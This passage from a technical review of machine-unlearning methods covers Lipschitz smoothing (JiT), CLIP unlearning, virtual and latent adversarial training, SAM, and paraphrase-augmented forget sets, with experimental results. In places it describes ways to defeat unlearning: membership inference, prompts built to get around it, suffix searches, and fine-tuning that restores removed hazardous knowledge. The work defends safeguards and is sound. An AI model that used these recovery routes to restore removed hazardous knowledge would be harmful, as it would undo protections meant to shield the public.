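For example, a colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "rocket" a probability of 0.95 for the original, 0.60 for one noisy copy and 0.20 for another. The outputs for the noisy copies differ from the original output by 0.49 and 1.06. Dividing these differences by the length of the noise gives ratios of 0.018 and 0.038, and the loss is their average, 0.028.

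In the last step, Foster and colleagues hold the copies' outputs fixed, so the update moves the original's output towards those of the copies, from 0.95 towards 0.60 and 0.20. The classifier forgets because noise that hides the rocket makes it unsure or wrong about the copies, and training then gives the original photo the same unsure or wrong output. If the noise is too weak to change the classifier's answer, there is no different answer to move the original towards. Foster and colleagues had this problem with their largest model, a transformer of about 300 million parameters, which needed stronger noise before it forgot anything.

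At a fixed σ, dividing by the noise length mostly rescales the loss, because the highs and lows among 3,072 random numbers average out and the length varies by only about 1% from copy to copy. The loss is an average over random directions, whereas the local constant L(x₀, r) is a maximum over all directions, so a low loss does not prove that the bound holds. Foster and colleagues accept that JiT comes with no certificate and warn that an organisation could wrongly believe it had removed someone's data.

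### The information-gain argument

Why should flattening the output remove what a sample taught the model? Foster and colleagues tie a sample's influence to the information that the model gained by seeing it, an idea they take from work on experimental design. One simple way to write the gain uses the entropy H, which measures how uncertain the model's output is:

$$\text{Gain}(x)=H\big(\text{output for }x\mid\text{trained without }x\big)-H\big(\text{output for }x\mid\text{trained with }x\big)$$

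Suppose a two-class model trained without the rocket photo gives it a probability of 0.5 for "rocket", and training on the photo raises this to 0.95. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so the model learned a lot from the photo. If other rocket photos had already raised the probability to 0.94, the entropy would fall by only about 0.03.

Measuring the gain directly would mean retraining the model without each sample, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. JiT instead uses the shape of the function the model computes. A model has to memorise a sample if it could not have inferred the answer from other samples, and its output then tends to form a bump, higher at the sample than just beside it. Flattening the bump removes what only this sample contributed. If neighbouring samples already imply the answer, there is no bump, and JiT should leave the model mostly unchanged.

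This is the right behaviour for a privacy request, where the standard is a retrained model. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (*CoUn*, 2025) retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of its data. It still labelled 97.42% of the removed truck images correctly, because plenty of other truck images remained in the training data. When they removed every truck image, the retrained model labelled none correctly and labelled 69.32% of them as automobiles.

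### What JiT did to image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested three kinds of removal: a whole class, a subgroup within a broader class, and 100 random images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two classifiers, a convolutional network (VGG11) and a vision transformer (ViT). "Retrained" is the accuracy on the removed images for a model trained without them.

| Removed images | Classifier | Removed: before | Removed: after JiT | Removed: retrained | Others: before | Others: after JiT |
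|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One celebrity's face | VGG11 | 93.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| All rockets | VGG11 | 77.0 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| All rockets | ViT | 94.7 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| All lamps | ViT | 97.2 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| Babies, within "people" | ViT | 96.4 | 0.0 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 87.4 |
| 100 random images | ViT | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.0 |

JiT's results for the face and the rockets on VGG11 are good for a method that doesn't use the retain set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, it cut accuracy on the removed class from 100% to 10%, while accuracy on the rest fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. It was also more than five times as fast as Boundary Shrinking, the best of the other methods that use no retain data.

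JiT clearly failed on lamps, because the transformer still classified almost all of them correctly after unlearning. This is partly due to tuning. Foster and colleagues searched for good settings on one class and reused them for all the others, although they describe the method as sensitive to those settings.

Foster and colleagues also tested the transformer with a membership inference attack, a program that guesses from a model's output whether an image was in the training data. Before unlearning, the attack identified 94.4% of the removed rockets as training images. After JiT, it identified only 4.3%, close to the 3.2% for a retrained model. But the transformer still labelled 51.9% of the removed rockets correctly. JiT had removed the signs that the model had trained on these photos, but the model could still recognise about half of them. That might be acceptable for privacy, but it is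 a poor result if the aim is to stop the model giving the right answer.

### The extension to CLIP

JiT perturbs pixels. *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* (Kravets and Namboodiri, 2024) applies the same penalty to CLIP, a model that also takes text as input. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each outputs a single vector, and training has placed the vectors of matching images and captions close together. (Papers on CLIP call these vectors embeddings, but they are the networks' final outputs, unlike a language model's input embeddings.) To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's vector with those of captions such as "A photo of a Pekinese", one for each class, and picks the closest.

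A caption can't take Gaussian noise directly, so Kravets and Namboodiri used a noisy image as a stand-in for a noisy caption, on the grounds that CLIP gives matching images and captions similar vectors. With x for an image of the class, c for its caption, and g and h for the image and text networks, their loss is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\|g(x)-g(x+\xi_j)\|}{\|\xi_j\|}+\frac{\|h(c)-g(x+\xi_j)\|}{\|\xi_j\|}\right)$$

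Kravets and Namboodiri found that the penalty alone was sometimes too weak a signal, so they built a procedure around it. The procedure starts with little noise and changes only the layers that matter most for the target class. If CLIP still recognises the class, the procedure adds more noise and changes more layers. It needs no real photos because it uses images made by adjusting random pixels until CLIP assigns them to the target class.

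Averaged over twelve classes from four datasets, accuracy on the target class fell from 66.9% to 4.6%, while accuracy on the other classes in the same dataset barely changed, from 64.8% to 64.4%. Without the text term, accuracy on the target class fell only to 60.6%, so smoothing the image side alone did little to weaken the association between image and caption. This suggests that smoothing one form of an item may not make the model forget its other forms.

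Kravets and Namboodiri also ran something close to a rewording test, replacing the caption with three new ones, such as "We can see a Pekinese in this image". With these captions, CLIP's accuracy on the target classes fell from 52.2% before unlearning to 13.3% after. About a quarter of the original accuracy remained, compared with about 7% for the caption used in training. The forgetting carried over to the new captions, though not completely. This was an easy test, because the class name stayed the same.

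When Kravets and Namboodiri used a caption to search for pictures of a removed class with CLIP, the share of correct first results fell from 83.3% before unlearning to 8.0% after. When they searched with another picture, it fell only from 41.7% to 33.3%. They conclude that the method breaks the link between text and image but leaves most of the visual information in place. They consider this enough for forgetting a class, since the original CLIP can also match pictures of things it cannot name. This is less reassuring for hazardous knowledge, because someone might restore the link.

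### A flat output can still be the right answer

The lamps and rockets point to a weakness in the logic of smoothing, which a classifier with a single input makes easy to see. Let its probability for the old answer be

$$f(x)=\text{sigmoid}(4x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

This curve rises from near 0 on the left, through 0.5 at x = 0, to near 1 on the right. Its slope is 4f(x)(1 − f(x)). For tiny noise, a Lipschitz penalty measures this slope.

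At x = 0.25, the output is 0.73, which indicates moderate confidence in the answer. The slope is 0.79, so the penalty is large. At x = 1.5, the output is 0.998, which indicates near certainty, but the slope is only 0.01 and the penalty is about eighty times smaller. A penalty on steepness is therefore weakest where the model's confidence in the answer is highest.

The penalty can even push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose training may change only the multiplier, which starts at 4. At x = 0.25, lowering it to 3 reduces the slope to 0.65 and the output to 0.68, so the model becomes less sure, as intended. At x = 1.5, lowering it to 3 would raise the slope to 0.03, but raising it to 5 reduces the slope to 0.003. A penalty on the exact slope would therefore raise the multiplier and make the model slightly more certain of the answer it was meant to forget. JiT only approximates the slope,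 so its updates can differ, but nothing in the penalty favours a flat wrong answer over a flat right one.

The bound also applies to a fact the model still knows. If the probability of "Lun" is 0.9 for the original question, with a local Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and a radius of 0.2, then it is at least 0.8 everywhere in the region. Smoothing has therefore made the model recall the fact more reliably near the original question. Replacing the noise with real paraphrases would not help either, because if the model already answers "Lunaris Prism" to all of them with the same probability, the penalty is zero from the start.

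JiT would probably change little when used to remove a widely published hazardous procedure, although this is an inference from the formula and the image experiments, and nobody has measured it in a language model. JiT is designed to change little where a sample can be inferred from its neighbours, as is the case for a procedure described in different words across hundreds of papers, manuals and forum posts. The other descriptions all support the same answer, much as the remaining trucks did for Khalil and colleagues, so the output around any one description is likely to be flat and correct. By the information-gain argument, the model would have learned almost nothing from that description.

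Some of the image results fit this well. After JiT, the transformer was correct on 98.0% of 100 random images, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. But Foster and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for that test than for the others, which accounts for part of the small change.

The result for babies does not fit this pattern, because JiT took accuracy on them to zero even though a model retrained without them still labelled 93.2% of them as people. The retrained model presumably did so because it had seen men, women, boys and girls. Strong noise can overcome a plateau because some noisy copies land beyond its edge. In the sigmoid example, noise with σ = 1 moves about 7% of copies from x = 1.5 to below zero, where the output is under 0.5, while noise with σ = 0.25 practically never does. So JiT can remove knowledge that neighbouring examples support if the developer adds enough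 noise. In the baby test, accuracy on the other images fell from 95.7% to 87.4%, and Foster and colleagues treat such cases as over-forgetting.

### Forgetting first, then smoothing

A defender of smoothing has a good reply to all this, which is that smoothing should not have to do the forgetting. A separate loss can first make the answer wrong or uninformative at the target, and the smoothing can then spread that result through the neighbourhood. In a language model, the combined loss would be

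$$L_{total}=L_{forget}+\mu\,L_{smooth}+\lambda\,L_{retain}$$

where μ and λ set the weight of the smoothing and of the retain set. Now the bound works in the developer's favour, as in the first example with "Lun" at 0.01.

NPO could supply the first term. Another candidate is the loss in *BLADE* (2026), which pushes the model towards uncertainty and stops when it is uncertain enough. For a forget-set text of T tokens it is

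$$L_{forget}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

Here pₜ is the model's list of probabilities at position t, H is its entropy, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Entropy is largest, at log V, when every token is equally likely. With τ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss at a position reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 179 tokens, and that position then stops affecting training. The loss therefore can't grow without limit, as it can under gradient ascent. An uncertain model is also a sensible centre for a smooth region because its output favours no particular answer.

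Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's work on image classifiers gives the reply some support. His method, AMUN, finds an adversarial example near each forget-set image, a slightly altered copy that the classifier gets wrong, and trains the classifier on that copy with the wrong label. This lowers the classifier's confidence in the original image while leaving its behaviour elsewhere mostly unchanged. After AMUN had removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 image set, strong membership inference attacks did no better than chance. In his theoretical analysis, the model's Lipschitz constant is one of two things that determine how well AMUN works. A smooth model thus seems to work well with a loss that supplies a different answer, at least in image classifiers. However, AMUN is designed to match a retrained model, so its success is evidence about privacy, not about whether an answer has been made unavailable.

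As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used the combination, or the Lipschitz penalty alone, directly for language-model unlearning. Foster and colleagues limit their claims to classifiers and leave generative models to future work. Some language-model unlearning methods use noise for other purposes. PERMU adds it to the embeddings of selected tokens to produce wrong answers, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds it to hidden states for the retain set. Two techniques with similar names work differently. Label smoothing, which Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use to steady gradient ascent in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, changes the training targets. The attention smoothing in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) changes how the model weighs other tokens.

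The combination also requires a change to JiT, which holds the outputs for the noisy copies fixed and moves the original's output towards them. Suppose the forget loss has cut the probability of "Lun" to 0.01 for the original question, but it is still 0.9 for the noisy copies. JiT would then pull the original back up towards 0.9 and undo the forgetting. The smoothing term must instead hold the original's output fixed and train the copies to match it.

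## The case for smoothing against the worst perturbation: virtual adversarial training

Holding the original's output fixed stops the smoothing from undoing the forgetting, but random noise has a second weakness. A typical open model with 7 billion parameters represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and noise in that many dimensions has almost no length along any one direction. Let u be a direction of length 1 and ξ a noise vector of length r in n dimensions. On average, the noise divides its squared length evenly among n perpendicular directions, so

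$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\xi)^2\big]=\frac{r^2}{n},\qquad |u\cdot\xi|\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With n = 4,096, the typical component along u is 1/64 of the noise's length.

Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of "Lun" to 0.01 for the question about Veyra's employer, and that this probability rises by 0.5 per unit of distance in one direction and stays the same in all the others. Random noise of length 1 typically moves the input 1/64 of a unit in the sensitive direction, which changes the probability by about 0.008. A perturbation of the same length in exactly that direction raises the probability to 0.51. More noisy copies would hardly help, because the chance that a given copy has even a tenth of its length in that direction is below one in a billion. Noise would have to be about 64 times as long to typically move the input one unit in that direction, and noise that long would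 probably destroy the question's meaning. If the noise covers a whole 16-token prompt, it has 65,536 dimensions, and its typical component in any one direction falls to 1/256 of its length.

A real model may be sensitive in more directions than this. But researchers had found that image classifiers smoothed with random noise could still fail under a tiny perturbation in one particular direction, and this finding led to virtual adversarial training (VAT).

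### How VAT finds the worst direction

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure how far a perturbation shifts a model's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and p′ over the possible outputs y, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

This is zero if the lists are equal, and it is large when p′ gives a low probability to something that p considers likely. VAT looks for the perturbation δ* that produces the largest divergence within the perturbation radius r, then trains the model to reduce the divergence there:

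$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

$$\ell_{VAT}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Here θ̂ stands for the current parameters, which the update treats as constants. The clean prediction therefore stays fixed and the perturbed one moves towards it, which is the opposite of what JiT does.

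The older technique of adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct label. VAT replaces the label with the model's own prediction on the unperturbed input (hence "virtual"), so it also works on unlabelled examples.

Finding δ* takes a trick. The usual approach would be to follow the gradient of the divergence from δ = 0, but the divergence is zero there and can't be lower anywhere else, so the gradient is zero too. The curvature is more useful. For small perturbations,

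$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is the one with the greatest curvature, the leading eigenvector of H. Even for a single token, H has almost 17 million entries, so computing it in full is out of the question for a whole prompt. Power iteration avoids this. It starts from a random direction d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches d most along the direction of greatest curvature. The product Hd also needs no explicit H, because it is approximately the gradient of the divergence at a tiny step h along d, divided by h.

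One round can be enough. Suppose the curvature is 100 times as great in the worst direction as in every other. A random start in 4,096 dimensions has a component of 1/64 along the worst direction. This component grows to about 0.84 after one round and above 0.999 after two. If the curvature is only ten times as great, the component is about 0.15 after one round and 0.84 after two. Miyato and colleagues used a single round and found that more rounds brought no substantial improvement.

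For a prompt to a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and join them into one long vector s. Run the model and store its output probabilities p.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Run the model on s + hd, with h around one millionth, and measure the KL divergence from p.
4. Compute the gradient g of this divergence with respect to the perturbation.
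5. Set δ = r g/‖g‖, which points in the estimated worst direction and has length r.
6. Run the model on s + δ and measure the divergence from p again.
7. Adjust the parameters to reduce this second divergence, treating p and δ as fixed.

Training with VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. Without steps 3 and 4, the perturbation is random noise of length r. Miyato and colleagues call this variant random perturbation training and use it as their control. It penalises the sum of the curvature over all directions, while VAT penalises the largest curvature in any one direction.

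VAT comes closer to the local constant L(x₀, r) in the Lipschitz bound than a random average does, because that constant is also a maximum. It still gives no guarantee, because the curvature formula holds only for small perturbations and a single round of power iteration may miss the worst direction.

### From pixels to word embeddings

The original experiments perturbed images. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbs the word embeddings of a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, and trains it to classify texts. The test texts included film reviews from IMDB. The table gives error rates in per cent, with random perturbation as the control.

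| Task | No smoothing | Random noise | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Handwritten digits, 100 labels | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| Photos of ten kinds of object, 50,000 labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| Photos of ten kinds of object, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| House numbers, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| IMDB: favourable or unfavourable review | 7.39 | 6.78 | 5.91 |
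| Wikipedia pages by topic | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

VAT did best in every comparison, by the widest margin where labels were scarcest. On the IMDB reviews, noise achieved about 40% of VAT's improvement. These error rates measure how well the models classify new, unaltered examples. They show that smoothing in the worst direction is more efficient than smoothing with noise, but not that a smoothed model treats two wordings of a question alike.

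Training can make the penalty ineffective by making the embeddings very long, since a perturbation of fixed length then hardly changes them. Miyato and colleagues prevented this in their text experiments by normalising the embeddings. In unlearning, freezing the embeddings would be simpler.

VAT also changed which words lie close together. Without it, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", presumably because both fit the same places in a sentence. Training with random noise moved it to sixth. VAT moved it to 21st, because a classifier can't be smooth around "good" and still tell the two words apart unless the distance between them is greater than the perturbation radius. A small region around a word can therefore contain its opposite until training moves them apart, which can't happen if the embeddings are frozen.

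On short extracts from film reviews, VAT alone had a higher error rate (19.1%) than no smoothing (17.9%). Miyato and colleagues think the smoothing term outweighed the few labelled examples, so the model's predictions became more stable at the expense of accuracy. If a developer gave smoothing too much weight in unlearning, the model could lose correct answers to permitted questions in the same way.

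They also offered VAT on embeddings as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence against hostile inputs, because a perturbed embedding matches no actual word and a user who types text can't produce one. The worst direction might be one that no paraphrase ever takes, but as with the Lipschitz bound, this doesn't matter if the paraphrases lie inside the radius.

### What unlearning would have to change

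VAT takes whatever the model predicts at the clean input and spreads it to nearby inputs. Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. During training, the labels spread from the eight points through the clusters around them. Nobody appears to have run the experiment for unlearning, so the implications for it are derived from the formula.

Suppose the probability of "Lun" is 0.9 for the original question and 0.6 at the worst perturbation. With all other tokens lumped together, the KL divergence is 0.23, and training reduces it by raising the 0.6 towards 0.9. Applying ordinary VAT before the model has forgotten the answer would therefore teach it to name Veyra's employer more reliably. Now suppose a forget loss has already cut the probability to 0.01 for the original question, but it is still 0.6 at the worst perturbation. The divergence is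 0.86, and training with the same formula now spreads the forgetting by lowering the 0.6 towards 0.01.

So the reference distribution has to be the forgotten one. With q for the output that the developer wants at the target, the smoothing loss becomes

$$L_{smooth}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

A developer could take q from a frozen copy of the model after a first round of unlearning, or choose it directly, for example as a refusal. Unlike ordinary VAT or the Lipschitz penalty, this loss also penalizes a right answer that stays the same under perturbation, because the divergence between a refusal and a confident "Lunaris Prism" is large.

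The search also gets easier when q differs from the model's current output. The divergence is then not at its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is generally nonzero and the search can follow it without power iteration. Strictly speaking, this is adversarial training with q as the label, because VAT requires q to equal the current clean output.

A second change may be just as important, because the perturbation that shifts the output most may not be the one that reveals the fact. Suppose that after unlearning, the first token is "I" (as in "I don't know") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.09 and "Lun" with 0.01. One perturbation raises "Sorry" to 0.98 and leaves "I" and "Lun" at 0.01 each. Another leaks the fact by raising "Lun" to 0.60, with "I" at 0.36 and "Sorry" at 0.04. The KL divergence is 3.8 for the harmless perturbation and 0.86 for the leak, so VAT would use its update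 to smooth the choice between two refusals.

To avoid this, the search can maximise the probability of the old answer y directly:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$$

Unlike VAT, this requires labels, but that matters little in unlearning if the forget set already contains the answers.

### Latent adversarial training on Harry Potter and WMDP

As of October 2026, no published work appears to use VAT itself for unlearning in a language model. The newer smoothing methods also don't isolate the effect of searching for the worst perturbation to the prompt. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) combines two of the approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the embedding outputs of forget-set examples and training on paraphrases of them. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) pairs smoothing with an adversarially trained probe, a small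 classifier that reads hidden states. The best evidence on worst-case perturbations comes from methods that apply them to hidden states.

One of these, latent adversarial training (LAT), perturbs the model's hidden states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version that looks for perturbations that produce a specific unwanted output. It adds vectors to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, usually at four layers spread evenly through the model, with a limit on vector length at each layer. Gradient steps adjust these vectors until the model produces the text it should forget. The model is then trained on the unlearning loss with the vectors still in place. The method perturbs hidden states because later layers represent ideas more abstractly than embeddings do, so one perturbation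 there might stand in for many ways of asking.

To make Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues started with a method that trains the model on a version of the books with generic text in place of the original, and also trains it away from the original text. They compared this method with and without LAT by scoring how much familiarity with the books the model's answers showed.

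| Test | Original model | Unlearned | Unlearned with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Prompts designed to get around the unlearning | 0.463 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| A summary of the books in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| An extract from the books in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| General knowledge (MMLU; higher is better) | 0.467 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

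LAT lowered every familiarity score, although the difference for extracts is within the margin of error. Only the Spanish prompts in the table are strict rewordings; the others add instructions or information. Unlearning without LAT had already lowered the Spanish score by 94%, and LAT cut the remainder by about two thirds, so the experiment can't show whether LAT would fix a method that leaks badly in Spanish. It also didn't test English paraphrases.

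On WMDP, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU and to a modified gradient ascent. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it, close to the score for guessing. These are averages of only three runs, with standard errors of about five and three points. With RMU, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.2% to 28.4% without LAT and to 24.4% with it. LAT therefore seems to help unlearning carry over from technical prose to multiple-choice questions, the only change of wording that WMDP tests. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, another general exam, by 2.1.

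Much of the knowledge was still in the models after unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two forget-set examples. This restored biology accuracy to 63.0% after plain gradient ascent, as high as before unlearning, and to 55.4% after gradient ascent with LAT. Across methods and subjects, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Łucki and colleagues, that earlier unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. These results suggest that paraphrasing might also recover the knowledge, but they don't establish it, because a fact that retraining can restore might still be out of reach of any prompt.

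In a side experiment on training models to refuse harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues tried untargeted LAT, which looks for any perturbation that pushes the model away from the desired answer. It matched targeted LAT against some attacks and did much worse against others. VAT's search is also untargeted, so this result supports aiming the search at the old answer, though the experiment tested refusal rather than unlearning. LAT was also awkward to set up because its results depended on the choice of layers, dataset and perturbation size. None of the models had more than 10 billion parameters.

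### Latent adversarial unlearning on famous people

*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method for unlearning, called latent adversarial unlearning (LAU). LAU adds a vector of limited length to the hidden states at one early layer, the fourth in the main experiments. It adjusts the vector over six gradient steps to bring back the forgotten text, then trains the model with the vector added, using an ordinary forget loss. The versions based on gradient ascent and NPO are called AdvGA and AdvNPO.

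They tested both on ten people from RWKU. The forget set was text the original model had written about each person, and the score was ROUGE-L recall in per cent. "Neighbouring facts" are facts related to the person that the model is allowed to keep, such as the names of Harry Potter's best friends when the target is J. K. Rowling.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: removed facts | Llama 3 8B: neighbouring facts | Llama 3.1 8B: removed facts | Llama 3.1 8B: neighbouring facts |
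|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |

On both models, AdvNPO left less than half as much of the targeted knowledge as NPO did. On Llama 3, the score fell by similar amounts for all three kinds of test prompt: from 46.6 to 19.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, from 39.0 to 14.7 on direct questions, and from 35.3 to 12.0 on questions written to get around unlearning. Some of the questions in the last group are ordinary questions reworded more conversationally, so this is the closest to a paraphrase test among the worst-case methods. However, each figure is an average over one kind of prompt, not a worst-case leak rate.

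The abstract puts the loss of neighbouring knowledge at less than 11.6%, but the scores in the table show a relative loss of 15.7% for AdvNPO on Llama 3 and 41% for AdvGA on Llama 3.1, each compared with the version without LAU. Results on the news part of MUSE were also less impressive. With a retain term that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's, LAU lowered the score for the knowledge it was meant to remove from 54.8 to 43.1, but it also lowered the score for permitted knowledge from 48.9 to 43.4.

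Yuan and colleagues then varied which layer they perturbed. Perturbing the early layers worked best and perturbing the late ones made almost no difference, but perturbing the embeddings themselves had no benefit at all, which is evidence against applying VAT to embeddings. Their explanation is that perturbing the embeddings alters the whole prompt, whereas the hostile inputs they had in mind only add something to the end of it. A paraphrase also alters the whole prompt, so if they are right, VAT on embeddings could still help against paraphrases. The result comes from a single unlearned model, but it is the most direct evidence on where to perturb.

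When the perturbation was a small random vector, with no gradient steps to search for a worse one, the model still forgot more than it did without any perturbation. Adding steps helped at first and then began to hurt. Part of LAU's advantage therefore comes from perturbing the hidden states in any direction. The 1/64 argument suggests that random vectors should do almost nothing here, so it evidently doesn't describe the whole effect.

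Finally, Yuan and colleagues ran an automated search for text that brings back removed facts when added to a question. It raised scores nearly twice as much for models unlearned without LAU as for those unlearned with it. Such text looks nothing like an ordinary paraphrase, so a model could resist it and still reveal a removed fact when the question is reworded. An obvious next experiment is to run AdvNPO on TOFU's rephrased questions, where plain NPO did badly in *TULIP*.

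### Smoothing over parameters instead of inputs

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resembles these methods on paper, since it also trains against a worst-case perturbation. The difference is that SAM perturbs the model's parameters and leaves the input alone. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use it against someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model to recover what it lost. They showed that one pass over a few dozen forget-set examples could undo NPO on WMDP's biology questions. With Δ for the change in the parameters and ρ for its maximum length, their loss is

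$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}L_{forget}(\theta+\Delta)+\lambda L_{retain}(\theta)\Big]$$

For small ρ, the inner maximum has a simple approximation:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}L_{forget}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{forget}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{forget}(\theta)\|$$

The extra term penalises a forget loss that changes quickly with the parameters, whereas VAT penalises outputs that change quickly with the input. A model could in principle have one kind of smoothness without the other.

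In practice, smoothing against changes to a model's weights seems to give some protection against changes to its inputs too. Fan and colleagues report that SAM and related kinds of smoothing also made unlearned models more resistant to prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that SAM made neural networks in general more robust to perturbed inputs than standard training did, without lowering their accuracy on clean ones. They suggest that in some settings SAM could replace adversarial training and require less computation.

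A single layer shows why the two can overlap. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a perturbation δ of the input has exactly the same effect as a particular change in the matrix:

$$W(x+\delta)=\Big(W+\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x$$

A layer that tolerates every small change in W therefore also tolerates some small changes in x. But a change in W is equivalent to a given change in x for only one input vector at a time, and a paraphrase may shift each of a prompt's many vectors differently. SAM also chooses its perturbation to undo the forgetting across a batch of examples, not to imitate a rewording of one of them. The improvement on hostile prompts is a reason to try SAM on paraphrases, but it doesn't show that SAM works on them.

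## Two rival views: train on the rewordings, or change the representations

SAM and the other smoothing methods all deal with changes that are small by some measure. A paraphrase keeps a question's meaning but can change its embeddings by a large amount. For example, if every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, "Which company has Ainsley Veyra worked for since 2019?" and "Name the firm that has employed Ainsley Veyra since 2019." have different tokens in each of the first ten positions. If the embeddings of any two different tokens are a distance D apart, the prompts are at least √10 × D apart, or about 3.2D. Replacing "Ainsley Veyra" with a colleague's name changes only two tokens and moves the prompt by √2 × D, or about 1.4D. A perturbation radius wide enough to reach the paraphrase would therefore also cover questions about people the model should still know.

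Most of the distance here comes from the new word order, so it would remain even though real embeddings are not evenly spaced and probably place "firm" close to "company". A developer can respond by adding the rewordings to the forget set. The rival view is that any such list will miss some rewordings, so unlearning should act on the model's hidden states.

### How paraphrases enter the forget set

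The gradient from a single prompt may reflect only a narrow linguistic context, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recover-to-Forget*, while the average over several wordings comes closer to the fact itself. With x₁ to x_M for the wordings of a question, y for its answer and ℓ for any forget loss, such as gradient ascent or NPO, the loss becomes

$$L_{para}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_\theta(x_j,y)\right]$$

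Suppose each of five gradients has two equally long parts, one shared by all the wordings and one specific to its own wording. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, averaging the gradients keeps the shared part at full length but shrinks the specific part to 1/√5 of its original length, or about 45%. The update then affects the fact more and the phrasing less.

Liu and colleagues generate five paraphrases per target with T5 and BART, two older language models, and filter them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors for two sentences point in the same direction. This filter can miss changes in meaning. One of their own examples of a paraphrase for "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris is the capital of which country?", which has a different answer. The two questions share most of their words, so the reversed one may well pass the filter.

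Yoon and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the variants. They discard any that change a name, alter the relationship in question or add information. They then discard variants that are too similar to one another in spelling, because a variant that only swaps two words adds little. When they replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model, the paraphrases protected the unlearned model almost as well. A developer can run a model of that size privately, which matters if the text to paraphrase is hazardous.

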